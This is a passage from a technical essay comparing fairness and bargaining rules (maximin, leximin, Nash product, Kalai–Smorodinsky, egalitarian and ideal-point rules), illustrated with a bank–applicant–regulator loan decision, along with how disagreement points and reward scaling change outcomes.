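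But the compensation argument requires the applicant to actually pay the bank. If the law caps the interest rate, the bank stays at 0.30, even though the applicant could have compensated it in principle. If the law allows the higher rate, that rate belongs in the matrix as a fourth action. The product and the minimum then choose it too, so the argument is strongest when the choice between the rules matters least.

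### The worst-off party

Maximin scores an action by its lowest reward:

S(a) = minᵢ E[Rᵢ(a | x)]

The moral idea is to judge an arrangement from the position of whoever does worst under it. It is most closely associated with the philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) applied it to the basic institutions of a society. Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society from an "original position", in which nobody knows what their own place in that society will be.

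In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), Harsanyi argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In his example, someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or a much better one in Chicago, but flying to Chicago carries a tiny risk of a plane crash. Maximin ranks options only by their worst possible outcome, so someone following it would take the dull job. Harsanyi thought people in the original position should weigh outcomes by their probabilities instead, as they would anywhere else. If they were equally likely to end up as anyone, they would then choose the highest average welfare.

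Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, had already called maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things", and defended the first with reasons that don't depend on the second. I think this distinction counts against the flight example, which involves only one person and so isn't about fairness between people.

It doesn't apply to a version with no uncertainty. Suppose the bank replaces the lower amount with a full loan that involves months of extra paperwork. The paperwork raises the bank's reward from 0.30 to 0.31 and cuts the applicant's from 1.00 to 0.32. The regulator's stays at 0.65. Maximin chooses the loan with the paperwork, giving up 0.68 of the applicant's reward for 0.01 of the bank's.

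Rawls knew about cases like this and considered them unrealistic. That may be reasonable for the institutions of a whole society, where policies that greatly help the worst-off are usually available. But a loan officer choosing among three options could face these numbers.

Maximin can also favour a party that has little to gain. Nicosia, Pacifici and Pferschy (2015) point out that it may impose large losses on the others for the sake of someone who couldn't have done well under any option (*Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource*). If we added a credit-reference agency whose rewards were 0.03 for granting, 0.04 for the lower amount and 0.05 for refusal, it would be the worst-off party under every option, and maximin would now refuse the loan. A natural fix is to measure each party's reward against the best it could have had, as some bargaining rules do.

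### Leximin

Leximin breaks maximin's ties by comparing rewards for the next-worst-off party. Here the lowest rewards already differ, so leximin also chooses the lower amount. Shenoy and Martin note that Rawls also stated a version of leximin, which moves from the worst-off group to the second-worst-off and eventually to the best-off.

Besides breaking ties, leximin avoids maximin's violation of separability, the requirement that a person who is indifferent between two options should not affect how they are ranked. Endriss shows the violation with the rewards (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5). Maximin treats them as equal because both have a minimum of 1. If the first person's reward rises by 10 in both options, the minimums become 7 and 3, and maximin prefers the first option, even though the first person is still indifferent. Leximin prefers the first option both before and after the increase.

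When rewards can take any value, no single number can represent leximin's ranking, so software can't apply leximin by the usual method of scoring each action and choosing the highest. Endriss approximates leximin by multiplying the lowest reward by 1, the next lowest by a small number α, the next by α², and so on, then adding the results. With three parties and rewards rounded to two decimal places, α = 0.001 reproduces leximin exactly, because differences at later positions can't outweigh a difference of 0.01 at an earlier one.

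None of this answers the complaint about the paperwork. Leximin also chooses it, because the bank's extra 0.01 comes first in the comparison.

### The product

The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the rewards:

S(a) = Πᵢ E[Rᵢ(a | x)]

The product rule rests on the moral idea that equal percentage changes matter equally. Moving from the full loan to the lower amount multiplies the bank's reward by 1.5, the applicant's by 0.6 and the regulator's by about 0.92. Together these changes multiply the score by about 0.83, so the bank's proportional gain is too small to offset the other two parties' losses. A given number of points counts for more when it goes to a party with less, but the product still takes account of the better-off parties, whom maximin ignores. Endriss compares (4, 4) with (2, 6). Both pairs sum to 8, but their products are 16 and 12, so the product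 rule chooses the equal pair.

For positive rewards, the four axioms above single out the product if each party's unit is arbitrary, just as they single out the sum if each party's zero point is arbitrary.

The product rule has difficulty with rewards near zero, where a small error can change its ranking. Suppose the bank's reward for granting the full loan were 0.02 instead of 0.30. The full loan would still have the highest sum, by 1.67 to 1.65, but its product would be 0.013, below even refusal's 0.024. If the reward model had estimated 0.04 instead, the product would have doubled and the full loan would have moved ahead of refusal. An error of 0.02 in the applicant's reward of 1.00 would have changed the product by only 2%.

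A defender can say that this is intended, since an action that leaves one party with almost nothing should need an exceptional justification. That is persuasive if 0 means something terrible. If 0 is only the bottom of a questionnaire's scale, the rule protects a party from an outcome that isn't disastrous. Bargaining theory deals with this by measuring gains from a disagreement point, so the result depends heavily on which point is chosen.

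### Proportional fairness

Proportional fairness, in the form usually programmed, adds up the logarithms of the rewards:

S(a) = Σᵢ log E[Rᵢ(a | x)]

Adding the logarithms of the rewards ranks the options in the same order as the Nash product, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and taking logarithms never changes which of two positive numbers is larger. With natural logarithms, the loan scores are −1.63 for granting, −1.82 for the lower amount and −3.73 for refusal. Vineis and colleagues note the equivalence but list the two rules separately among their six compromise functions, so a user who ranks all six is comparing at most five different rules. The plain sum, which would have been a useful baseline, isn't among the six.

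The logarithmic form often works better on a computer, because the product of many small rewards can become too small to store accurately.

The name originally referred to a test, which an option passes if the parties' percentage changes from switching to any alternative add up to zero or less. According to Cao and colleagues, Frank Kelly and co-authors coined the name in 1998, after telecommunications researchers had begun using the idea.

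None of the loan actions passes. Switching from the full loan to the lower amount changes the bank's reward by +50%, the applicant's by −40% and the regulator's by about −7.7%, for a total of +2.3%. Switching back changes them by −33.3%, +66.7% and +8.3%, for a total of +41.7%. The percentages differ because the two switches start from different rewards. Refusal fails by a much larger margin, since switching to the full loan multiplies the applicant's reward by ten.

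Nicosia and colleagues prove that at most one option can pass, counting options with identical rewards as one, and that it must have the highest product. The second claim holds because, for any alternative, the ratios of the parties' rewards under the alternative to their rewards under the passing option average at most 1. The geometric mean of positive numbers never exceeds their average, so the product of these ratios is also at most 1, and the alternative's product is no higher than the passing option's.

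The converse holds when the options can vary smoothly and any mixture of two is also available, as with shares of bandwidth. With three separate actions, one still has the highest product even when none passes the test. A lender who describes a decision as "proportionally fair" should therefore say whether it passed the test or only had the highest product.

### Transfers between parties

The economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton proposed the transfer principle in the early twentieth century. For example, if a slightly higher interest rate on the full loan moves 0.10 from the applicant to the bank, the rewards become 0.40, 0.90 and 0.65. The total stays at 1.95, the product rises from 0.195 to 0.234, and the minimum rises from 0.30 to 0.40.

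In the weak form of the principle, such a transfer must not lower an action's ranking. In the strict form, it must raise it. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) adopts the weak form because the strict one would exclude the sum, which never responds to a transfer at all. The other rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Weak form | Strict form |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | No |
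| Maximin | Yes | No |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes |
| Nash product | Yes | Yes, if all rewards are positive |

Maximin fails the strict form because transfers among better-off parties don't change the minimum. If the applicant gives 0.10 to the regulator instead, the minimum stays at 0.30.

The weak form excludes some rules that look reasonable. Scoring an action by its median reward treats the parties alike, but if the rewards are (0.1, 0.5, 0.9), moving 0.20 from the middle party to the worst-off gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.9) and lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.3. Hybrids can fail too. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* corrects an earlier claim about one such function, which satisfies the principle with two parties but not always with more.

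Pigou–Dalton doesn't rank the full loan against the lower amount, because moving from one to the other reduces the total by 0.30. A stronger condition, named after the economist Peter Hammond, drops the requirement that the total stay fixed. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity axioms* (2026) states it formally. If one party gains, a better-off party loses but stays ahead, and everyone else is unaffected, the new situation must rank at least as high as the old one.

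This is the paperwork case. Maximin and leximin satisfy Hammond's condition, but the sum and the product violate it and reject the paperwork. Anyone who finds that case absurd has reason to settle for Pigou–Dalton, which requires fairness only when it doesn't lower the total reward.

### One family with an adjustable parameter

The sum, the product and the minimum belong to one family, the power means:

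Mₚ(a) = ( (1/n) Σᵢ E[Rᵢ(a | x)]ᵖ )^(1/p)

Here *n* is the number of parties, and the designer chooses *p*. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, which ranks actions in the same order as the sum. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as *p* approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, which ranks actions in the same order as the product. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest reward.

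| p | Grant | Lower amount | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.650 | 0.550 | 0.367 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.580 | 0.545 | 0.288 |
| −0.5 | 0.544 | 0.543 | 0.247 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.511 | 0.540 | 0.212 |
| −2 | 0.455 | 0.535 | 0.166 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.100 |

As p falls from 1 to −2, the choice switches from the full loan to the lower amount at about p = −0.53. The lower amount's score barely changes because its three rewards are close together. The full loan's score falls steadily because the bank's reward of 0.30 increasingly determines it.

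It is hard to judge directly whether *p* should be −0.4 or −0.6. It is easier to judge how much more a very small gain should count for a party at 0.30 than for a party at 1.00. The ratio is (1.00/0.30) raised to the power 1 − p, which is 1 for the sum, about 3.3 for the product, a little over 6 at the turning point and about 11 at p = −1. Someone who would give the bank a small gain even if the applicant lost ten times as much should probably prefer the lower amount.

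*Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (2018) reports that a short list of axioms, including symmetry, continuity and the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, leaves only the members of the family with *p* no greater than 1. Maximin is the limit of these members as *p* decreases. Above 1 the transfer principle fails, as *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) also shows using a different parameter. At *p* = 2, the rule ranks (2, 6) above (4, 4), and as *p* grows it approaches a rule that depends only on the best-off party.

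If the numbers are harms to minimise instead of rewards to maximise, the range of *p* that favours equality reverses. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) explains that values above 1 then favour equality, because they give extra weight to the largest harm. A developer who replaces rewards with losses but keeps the old value of *p* could therefore get a rule that favours inequality.

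Bertsimas and colleagues use the same family with a parameter α = 1 − p, which they call inequality aversion. They suggest choosing α as a long-term decision that applies to all of an organisation's cases. A bank, for example, would fix the value before looking at individual applications, so that nobody could adjust it to get a preferred answer on a particular loan.

### The price of fairness

Choosing a fairer action can reduce the total reward. The price of fairness expresses the reduction as a share of the largest possible total:

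Price of fairness = (highest total − total under the fair rule) / highest total

In the loan case, maximin reduces the total by (1.95 − 1.65)/1.95 = 0.30/1.95, or about 15%. The product doesn't reduce it, because the product and the sum choose the same action. But maximising the total leaves the worst-off party with 0.30, a third less than the 0.45 it could have had.

A small network shows how the rules trade total traffic against the worst-off user's share. Two links in a row can each carry one unit of traffic. Two users need one link each, and a third needs both. Maximizing the sum gives each of the first two users a full unit and the third nothing, for a total of 2. Maximin gives all three half a unit, for a total of 1.5, which is 25% below the maximum. Maximizing the product gives the third user a third of a unit and the others two-thirds each, for a total of about 1.67, which is about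 17% below the maximum.

With three parties, maximin can give a total reward up to 25% below the largest possible total, provided that mixtures of options are available and every party has the same maximum achievable reward. This figure follows from a general bound by Bertsimas and colleagues, which limits the loss under maximin to 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² with *n* parties. With a hundred parties, the bound is 96% for maximin and 81% for the product. Cao and colleagues sharpen the bounds for the product, lowering the two-party bound from 8.6% to 6.7%. They also show that the loss can be much higher when the parties' maximum rewards are very unequal.

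These limits don't apply to the loan, which has three separate actions and unequal maximums. For example, if the paperwork replaces the lower amount, maximin loses 34% of the highest possible total (0.67/1.95). The product doesn't always lose less than maximin. Nicosia and colleagues prove that with two parties, an option that passes the proportional fairness test never has a lower total than the maximin choice, but with three parties it can.

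Worst cases may also be rare. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) studies how much maximin reduces total utility when the parties' utilities are random. It cites an earlier result in which, under fairly restrictive assumptions, a maximin allocation comes close to the highest total as the problem grows. A bank could calculate the reduction on a sample of its past applications, which would be more informative than a bound for a hundred hypothetical parties.

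The measure favors the sum, because it counts any shortfall from the highest sum as a loss. Someone who thinks the bank's extra 0.15 matters more than the other parties' combined loss of 0.45 would not see the 15% as a loss of anything valuable. Like the sum, the measure also depends on comparable units. Dividing the applicant's row by 10, which reverses the choices of both rules, would cut the loss under maximin to about 5%.

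## How do bargaining rules and ideal-point rules choose?

The sum, the product and maximin use each reward directly from the matrix. Bargaining rules instead compare each reward with what the party would get without an agreement, called the disagreement point. Ideal-point rules measure how far each party falls short of its ideal, the highest reward it could get from any available action. In the loan case, the ideal point is 0.60 for the bank, 1.00 for the applicant and 0.65 for the regulator, and no single action delivers all three.

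### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, studied two people who can both gain by cooperating, but in more than one way. The solution is to multiply their gains over the disagreement point *d* and choose the option with the highest product:

S(a) = Πᵢ ( E[Rᵢ(a | x)] − dᵢ ), for actions that leave no party below dᵢ

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack want to barter but have no money. Under the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat but keeps his box, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife but keeps his hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so handing it over lowers the sum of their gains from 18 to 17. But it increases Jack's gain by a quarter and reduces Bill's by only a seventh, which raises the product from 56 to 60.

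Nash derived the product from four axioms, which Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states in modern form:

- Efficiency: the solution is Pareto efficient.
- Symmetry: if swapping the parties leaves the problem unchanged, they get equal rewards.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which agreement the parties reach.
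- Contraction independence: if some options disappear but the chosen one remains, it is still the choice.

The last axiom is often called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but it differs from Arrow's condition of the same name. Nash's axiom applies when some options are removed and preferences stay fixed, whereas Arrow's condition applies when the options stay fixed and people's preferences over some of them change.

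The proof for two parties starts by rescaling the rewards so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the point with the highest product is (1, 1). No available point can then have rewards that add up to more than 2, because some mixture of that point with (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The set of options therefore fits inside a larger symmetric set, bounded by the line where the rewards add up to 2. Efficiency and symmetry require choosing (1, 1) from the larger set, and contraction independence requires the same choice from the original set.

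Nash meant the solution as a prediction of what rational bargainers would agree on. This prediction has some theoretical support. Kıbrıs reports that Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed that when two people take turns making offers, the result approaches Nash's solution as the two become more patient. Other theorists treat the solution as advice to an arbitrator, who may have reason not to choose the outcome that rational bargainers would reach.

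Nash's solution gives a party less if it is cautious about risk. Kıbrıs imagines a country that is negotiating to join the European Union and must agree on what tariff, from 0 to 1, it may keep on EU imports. The country wants a high tariff. If both sides are neutral about risk, Nash's solution is a tariff of 1/2. If the country is cautious, so that its reward is the square root of the tariff, the solution drops to 1/3. A tough negotiator would exploit the other side's fear of ending up with nothing, but it is hard to see why a neutral arbitrator should do the same to a nervous loan applicant.

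### Monotonicity instead of independence

Contraction independence is the controversial axiom. Suppose a bank and an applicant can divide one point of reward however they like, and both get nothing if they disagree. By symmetry, each gets 0.50. If a new regulation then caps the applicant's reward at 0.50, the even split is still available, so it remains Nash's solution. The applicant now gets the maximum reward available to them, while the bank gets only half of its maximum.

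Nash's solution can also make a party worse off when its opportunities improve. Suppose the available loan terms give the bank and the applicant rewards of (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75), (1, 0) or any mixture of these. Nash's solution is (0.75, 0.75). The bank then adds a loan that gives (1, 0.70). With mixtures, the applicant could now get more than before at every positive level of the bank's reward. But the new loan has the highest product of the two rewards, 0.70 against about 0.56 for the old choice, so Nash's solution selects it and the applicant's reward drops from 0.75 to 0.70.

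Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of axioms for two-person bargaining. They dropped contraction independence and required individual monotonicity instead: if new options appear and nobody else's ideal changes, a party must not end up with less. Together with Nash's other three axioms, this leaves one solution. It gives each party the same share of the distance from its disagreement point to its ideal, and makes that share as large as possible:

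S(a) = minᵢ ( E[Rᵢ(a | x)] − dᵢ ) / ( uᵢ* − dᵢ )

Here uᵢ* is party *i*'s ideal, usually counting only the actions that leave nobody below the disagreement point. In the new loan example, both parties move up from 0.75 to about 0.77. In the regulation example, the bank gets 2/3 and the applicant 1/3, so each gets two-thirds of its ideal. It is debatable whether that is fairer than an even split. If nobody was going to choose the options that disappeared, losing them seems a poor reason to cut the applicant's reward by a third. Someone who sees an ideal as a legitimate claim could answer that the applicant's claim has shrunk.

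The proof resembles Nash's, but uses a smaller set where Nash's uses a larger one. The rewards are first rescaled so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution then gives both parties the same reward, *k*. The mixtures of (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (*k*, *k*) form a symmetric set, so the choice from it must be (*k*, *k*). The full set has the same ideal point, so adding the remaining options cannot reduce either party's reward. Since no option in the full set improves on (*k*, *k*) for one party without hurting the other, the choice stays the same.

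With a disagreement point of zero, each party's score in the loan case is its reward as a share of its ideal:

| Share of ideal | Grant | Lower amount | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Applicant | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Regulator | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Lowest share | **0.50** | **0.60** | **0.10** |

The rule selects the lower amount, as maximin does, but it avoids two of maximin's odder results. Maximin refused the loan because of a credit-reference agency whose rewards were 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. As shares of the agency's ideal, these become 0.60, 0.80 and 1.00, and the rule still selects the lower amount. In the paperwork case, maximin selected the paperwork loan, which gave the bank 0.01 more than the ordinary loan and the applicant 0.68 less. The applicant's share under the paperwork loan is only 0.32, so the rule selects the ordinary loan.

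A drawback of this fix is that a party with almost nothing at stake now counts as much as anyone else. If the agency's rewards were 0.05, 0.02 and 0.05, its share from the lower amount would be 0.40, and the rule would switch to the full loan because of a difference of 0.03.

### Waste with three or more parties

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is efficient for two parties who can mix their options freely, but it may not be for three. Suppose two applicants have to share one unit of credit, and the regulator can be fully satisfied however they divide it. Each party's ideal is 1. If all three move towards their ideals at the same rate, they stop at 0.5 each, because the applicants have used up the credit. But the regulator could have had 1 without making either applicant worse off. The formula above ranks the two outcomes equally, because the lowest share is 0.5 in both.

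*Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) fixes this by applying leximin to the shares, so that the next-lowest share breaks the tie. Imai proves that, for any number of parties, only this solution satisfies a version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky axioms that requires full efficiency. Imai's version is probably the better default for a programmer. With separate actions, the plain formula can score a wasteful option the same as a better one, even when there are only two parties. For instance, if the bank could earn 0.50 instead of 0.45 from the lower amount, the plain formula would score both versions at 0.60, because the applicant has the lowest share in each.

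### Equal gains

Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, is the origin of a third solution, usually called egalitarian. It looks at gains in points, without dividing by anyone's ideal:

S(a) = minᵢ ( E[Rᵢ(a | x)] − dᵢ ), for actions that leave no party below dᵢ

When parties can mix their options and throw reward away, this rule gives everyone an equal gain. With a disagreement point of zero, it is the same as maximin, so in the loan case it selects the lower amount, with a score of 0.45.

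The egalitarian solution satisfies a stronger form of monotonicity, under which new options never hurt anybody, even if they change the ideals. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, a new option that raises one party's ideal can leave another party worse off. However, the egalitarian solution is not scale invariant. In the tariff example with two risk-neutral sides, doubling all the EU's numbers leaves the tariff at 1/2 under both Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky. Under equal gains the tariff rises to 2/3, so the EU is worse off although its preferences haven't changed. Anyone who uses the egalitarian solution therefore has to defend the claim that a point of gain means the same for every party.

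### Distance to the ideal point

A different approach is to start from the ideal point and stay as close to it as possible. Yu (1973), in *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, called it the group's "utopia point", and called the distance from it the "group regret" of a decision. In the same year, Milan Zeleny published a method of this kind under the name compromise programming. The rule picks the action with the smallest value of

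Dₚ(a) = ( Σᵢ wᵢ ( uᵢ* − E[Rᵢ(a | x)] )ᵖ )^(1/p)

The weights *wᵢ* express how much each party counts. The parameter *p* determines how much extra emphasis large shortfalls get. At p = 1, the formula adds up the shortfalls, and with equal weights this ranks actions exactly as the sum of rewards does, because the ideals are the same for every action. At p = 2, it is the ordinary straight-line distance, the version Vineis and colleagues use. As *p* grows without limit, only the largest shortfall matters. *Some New Results on Compromise Solutions for Group Decision Problems* (1976) shows that, under fairly mild conditions, the solution changes continuously with *p*.

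With a weight of 1 for each party, the distances for the loan are:

| p | Grant | Lower amount | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| ∞ | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The full loan is closest to the ideal point every time. Under the full loan, only the bank falls short of its ideal, by 0.30, while under the lower amount the applicant falls short by 0.40. Even a rule that looks only at the largest shortfall therefore grants the full loan. Maximin doesn't, because it chooses by the lowest reward, and the bank's rewards are low under every action. A distance rule counts only the part of a low reward that another action could have avoided.

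The difference from Kalai–Smorodinsky comes from the units. If we divide each party's shortfall by the distance from its disagreement point to its ideal, minimizing the largest shortfall becomes identical to Kalai–Smorodinsky, since a party that falls 40% short has 60% of its possible gain. The bank's shortfall of 0.30 then counts as 0.50, because it is half of what the bank could have gained. The straight-line distances become 0.50 for the full loan and 0.48 for the lower amount, so the choice at p = 2 also switches to the lower amount.

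Opricović's *Compromise in Cooperative Game and the VIKOR Method* (2009) instead divides each party's shortfall by the gap between that party's best and worst available rewards. The VIKOR method, which Opricović developed for choosing between alternatives with conflicting criteria, then combines the sum of the shortfalls with the largest one. A practical weakness of VIKOR and many other ideal-point rules is that adding or removing an alternative can move the ideal and change the ranking of the others. The sum of undivided shortfalls is an exception, because moving the ideal changes every alternative's total by the same amount.

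The four solutions satisfy different conditions when the parties can mix their options freely. The table assumes two parties. For the distance rule, it also assumes equal weights, undivided shortfalls and a value of *p* between 1 and infinity.

| Solution | Scale invariance | Contraction independence | Individual monotonicity | Strong monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Yes | Yes | No | No |
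| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distance to ideal | No | No | Yes | No |

The distance rule looks weak on this list, since the egalitarian solution has all of its properties and two more. The distance rule's main advantage is that it responds to everybody's shortfall, while the egalitarian solution responds only to the smallest gain. The distance rule is also easy to explain to the people affected.

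### What happens if there is no agreement?

So far, the disagreement point has been zero, which is convenient but hard to justify. If the bank and the applicant don't agree, there is no loan, so the realistic disagreement point is what each party gets from a refusal: 0.60 for the bank, 0.10 for the applicant and 0.40 for the regulator.

Compared with no agreement, the bank would lose 0.30 from the full loan and 0.15 from the lower amount. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions therefore exclude both loans, leaving only refusal. The applicant would gain 0.90 from the full loan and the regulator 0.25, but these gains don't affect the decision because the bank has a veto.

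Nash considered only cases in which both people could gain, so his theory doesn't cover this one, where no action benefits the bank. Allowing lotteries wouldn't change this, since any chance of lending lowers the bank's expected reward below 0.60.

A third candidate for the disagreement point is the reward each party gets from the action it likes least. The Nash products under all three are:

| Disagreement point (bank, applicant, regulator) | Grant | Lower amount | Refuse | Choice |
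|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (0, 0, 0) | 0.195 | 0.162 | 0.024 | Grant |
| Each party's worst action (0.30, 0.10, 0.40) | 0 | 0.015 | 0 | Lower amount |
| Refusal (0.60, 0.10, 0.40) | Excluded | Excluded | 0 | Refuse |

So with the same rewards and the same rule, changing the disagreement point can lead to any of the three decisions, even if only the bank's disagreement reward changes. If the other two parties' disagreement rewards stay at zero, the choice switches from the full loan to the lower amount when the bank's passes about 0.11, and to refusal when it passes about 0.43.

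The distance rule grants the full loan in every row because it doesn't use a disagreement point. That avoids the veto, but the rule can also impose a loan on a bank that would rather refuse.

Whether the veto is a fault depends on what the compromise function is for. The veto accurately describes ordinary lending, because a bank doesn't have to lend to anyone. Kıbrıs notes that, in general, an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any one party can cause disagreement. But if the designer introduced a compromise function so that the bank wouldn't decide alone, using refusal as the disagreement point defeats that purpose. A disagreement point of zero isn't neutral either, because it represents a situation worse than any these parties actually face and treats the bank as if it had no good alternative to lending.

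The bank's veto disappears if the applicant can pay enough for the loan. Suppose a higher interest rate on the full loan moves reward from the applicant to the bank, point for point. If gains are measured from refusal, the Nash product is highest when 0.60 moves to the bank, which leaves the bank with 0.90 and the applicant with 0.40, each 0.30 better off than with refusal. If gains are measured from zero, it is highest when 0.35 moves and both have 0.65. The disagreement point therefore affects how much the loan costs, even though the applicant gets it in both cases.

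### Two losses that look like a gain

The condition that no party may fall below the disagreement point is easy to forget in code. In their appendix, Vineis and colleagues define the Nash bargaining solution as the action with the highest product of gains over all actions and omit this condition. The omission is harmless when the disagreement point is zero, because no reward is negative. The formula is then the plain Nash product, which makes three of their six compromise functions equivalent.

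With refusal as the disagreement point, the formula can choose an action that leaves two stakeholders worse off than refusal, because their two negative gains multiply to a positive number. Take a riskier applicant, for whom the regulator also prefers refusal. The regulator's rewards are 0.30 for granting the full loan, 0.35 for the lower amount and 0.40 for refusing. Granting the full loan now gives gains of −0.30, 0.90 and −0.10, whose product is 0.027. Doubling the bank's loss would double this score. The lower amount scores about 0.004 and refusal scores 0, so the program would grant the full loan, the action that both the bank and the regulator like least.

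The remedy is to remove every action that leaves any party below its disagreement point before multiplying the gains. Adding the logarithms of the gains instead also gives some protection, because a negative gain has no real logarithm and the program will usually report an error or an invalid number. Kalai–Smorodinsky needs a separate check for division by zero, which happens when refusal is the disagreement point because the bank's ideal and disagreement rewards are then both 0.60.

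### Three separate actions

The axioms assume that the set of possible rewards is convex, meaning that any mixture of two options is also an option. Kıbrıs explains this with a couple who can't decide between the park and the cinema. They can toss a coin, and each person's reward for the toss is the average of their rewards for the two outings. A bank that can grant a loan, lend less or refuse usually doesn't choose at random, so the assumption usually fails there.

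Without mixtures, the axioms can contradict each other. Suppose the only two actions give the bank and the applicant (0.4, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.4). Symmetry requires equal rewards, but neither action gives them. Nash's proof also fails, because it rules out points beyond the line by mixing them with the chosen point.

Monotonicity also fails. Suppose only the bank and the applicant are involved, the disagreement point is zero, and the bank at first offers only the full loan or nothing. Kalai–Smorodinsky grants the loan, by 0.50 to 0.10. When the bank adds the lower amount as an option, nobody's ideal changes, but the rule switches to that amount and the applicant's reward falls from 1.00 to 0.60, which individual monotonicity is supposed to prevent. The egalitarian solution makes the same switch, although it satisfies the stronger monotonicity condition when mixtures are available.

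The formulas still produce an answer for three actions, and it may be sensible, but a designer can't defend it by citing the original theorems. Kıbrıs refers to work by Herrero and by Zhou on bargaining without convexity.

### A common scale for two parties

The egalitarian solution needs comparable gains, and Kalai–Smorodinsky gets around this by measuring each party against its own ideal. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, propose a scale that uses only rankings. A party's score for an outcome is the share of all possible outcomes that it likes no better. A score of 0.9 means that only a tenth of the outcomes would have been better for that party. The compromise is the outcome whose lower score is as high as possible:

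max over outcomes *x* of min( ν(L₁(x)), ν(L₂(x)) )

L₁(x) is the set of outcomes that the first party ranks no higher than *x*, and ν measures the share of all outcomes in that set. So the rule applies maximin to positions in each party's ranking.

In one example, two people choose a point between 0 and 1. The first most prefers 0.1 and the second 0.5, and the second dislikes moving left twice as much as moving right. The compromise is 0.375, which is closer to the second person's favourite than the midpoint between their favourites, 0.3. Each person ranks 62.5% of the points no higher than the compromise. More generally, if the compromise is not a local optimum for either party, both rank the same share of the options no higher than it, and that share is at least half.

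Echenique and Núñez assume a continuous range of outcomes, but earlier writers defined similar rules for finite lists by counting. Each action gets a count from each party, which is the number of actions, including itself, that the party likes no better. The chosen action is the one whose lowest count is highest. In the loan case, the bank's counts are three for refusing, two for the lower amount and one for the full loan, and the applicant's are the reverse. The lowest count is two for the lower amount and one for each of the others, so the bank and the applicant would settle on the lower amount. The rule has no disagreement point, so the bank has no veto. Echenique and Núñez suggest adding an outside option in future work. They also design a negotiating procedure that leads to the compromise, but it uses offers and counter-offers between two people, and they expect it to be difficult to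 extend to more.

Like any measure based only on rankings, the scale ignores how strongly people feel. Echenique and Núñez describe it as a pragmatic proposal and don't claim to have solved the ethical problem of comparing people.

The compromise also depends on how one measures the share of outcomes. Suppose the bank can lend any amount from £100 to £10,000, and it always prefers to lend less while the applicant always wants more. If every pound of the range counts equally, the compromise is the midpoint, £5,050. It is £1,000 if equal percentage increases count equally, so that going from £100 to £200 covers as much of the range as going from £5,000 to £10,000. Echenique and Núñez prove that for any efficient outcome at which neither party has its favourite, some way of measuring the options makes that outcome a compromise.

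## How can scales, weights and lists of parties or options favour one side?

Before a rule can combine the parties' rewards, somebody has to choose a scale for each party's rewards, decide how much each party counts, and list the parties and the actions. Any of these choices can change the decision on the loan.

In a footnote, Vineis and colleagues assume "without loss of generality" that every reward lies between 0 and 1, to make the parties comparable. This is only partly right. A designer can always shrink rewards that have an upper and a lower limit to fit between 0 and 1 without changing what that party prefers. Shrinking everybody's rewards by the same factor is also harmless. But using different factors for different parties can change the decision, as dividing only the applicant's row by 10 did earlier.

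Suppose the bank measures its rewards in pounds of profit, and somebody must decide which profit is 0 and which is 1. Choosing these endpoints is already an interpersonal comparison, because it affects how much the bank's interests count when the parties' rewards are added. If the endpoints are the worst and best results on loans of about this size, the bank's row might be 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60. If they come from the bank's whole business, including loans of several million pounds, the same three profits might become 0.500, 0.515 and 0.530. Both rows describe the bank's preferences correctly and fit between 0 and 1. But when the loan shrinks to the lower amount, the bank gains 0.015 on the wider scale instead of 0.15, so its interests have a tenth of the influence on the sum.

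### Three ways to set a common scale

The best-known method, range scaling, sets each party's reward for its worst action to 0 and for its best action to 1. Zero-to-best scaling divides each party's rewards by that party's highest reward, which keeps the original zero. Variance scaling gives every party's rewards the same variance (the average squared distance from the party's mean reward).

Range scaling turns the loan matrix into this:

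| Party | Grant | Lower amount | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Applicant | 1 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Regulator | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |

The Nash product now selects the lower amount, which scores 0.222, instead of the full loan. The full loan and refusal both score 0, as they did when the disagreement point was each party's worst action.

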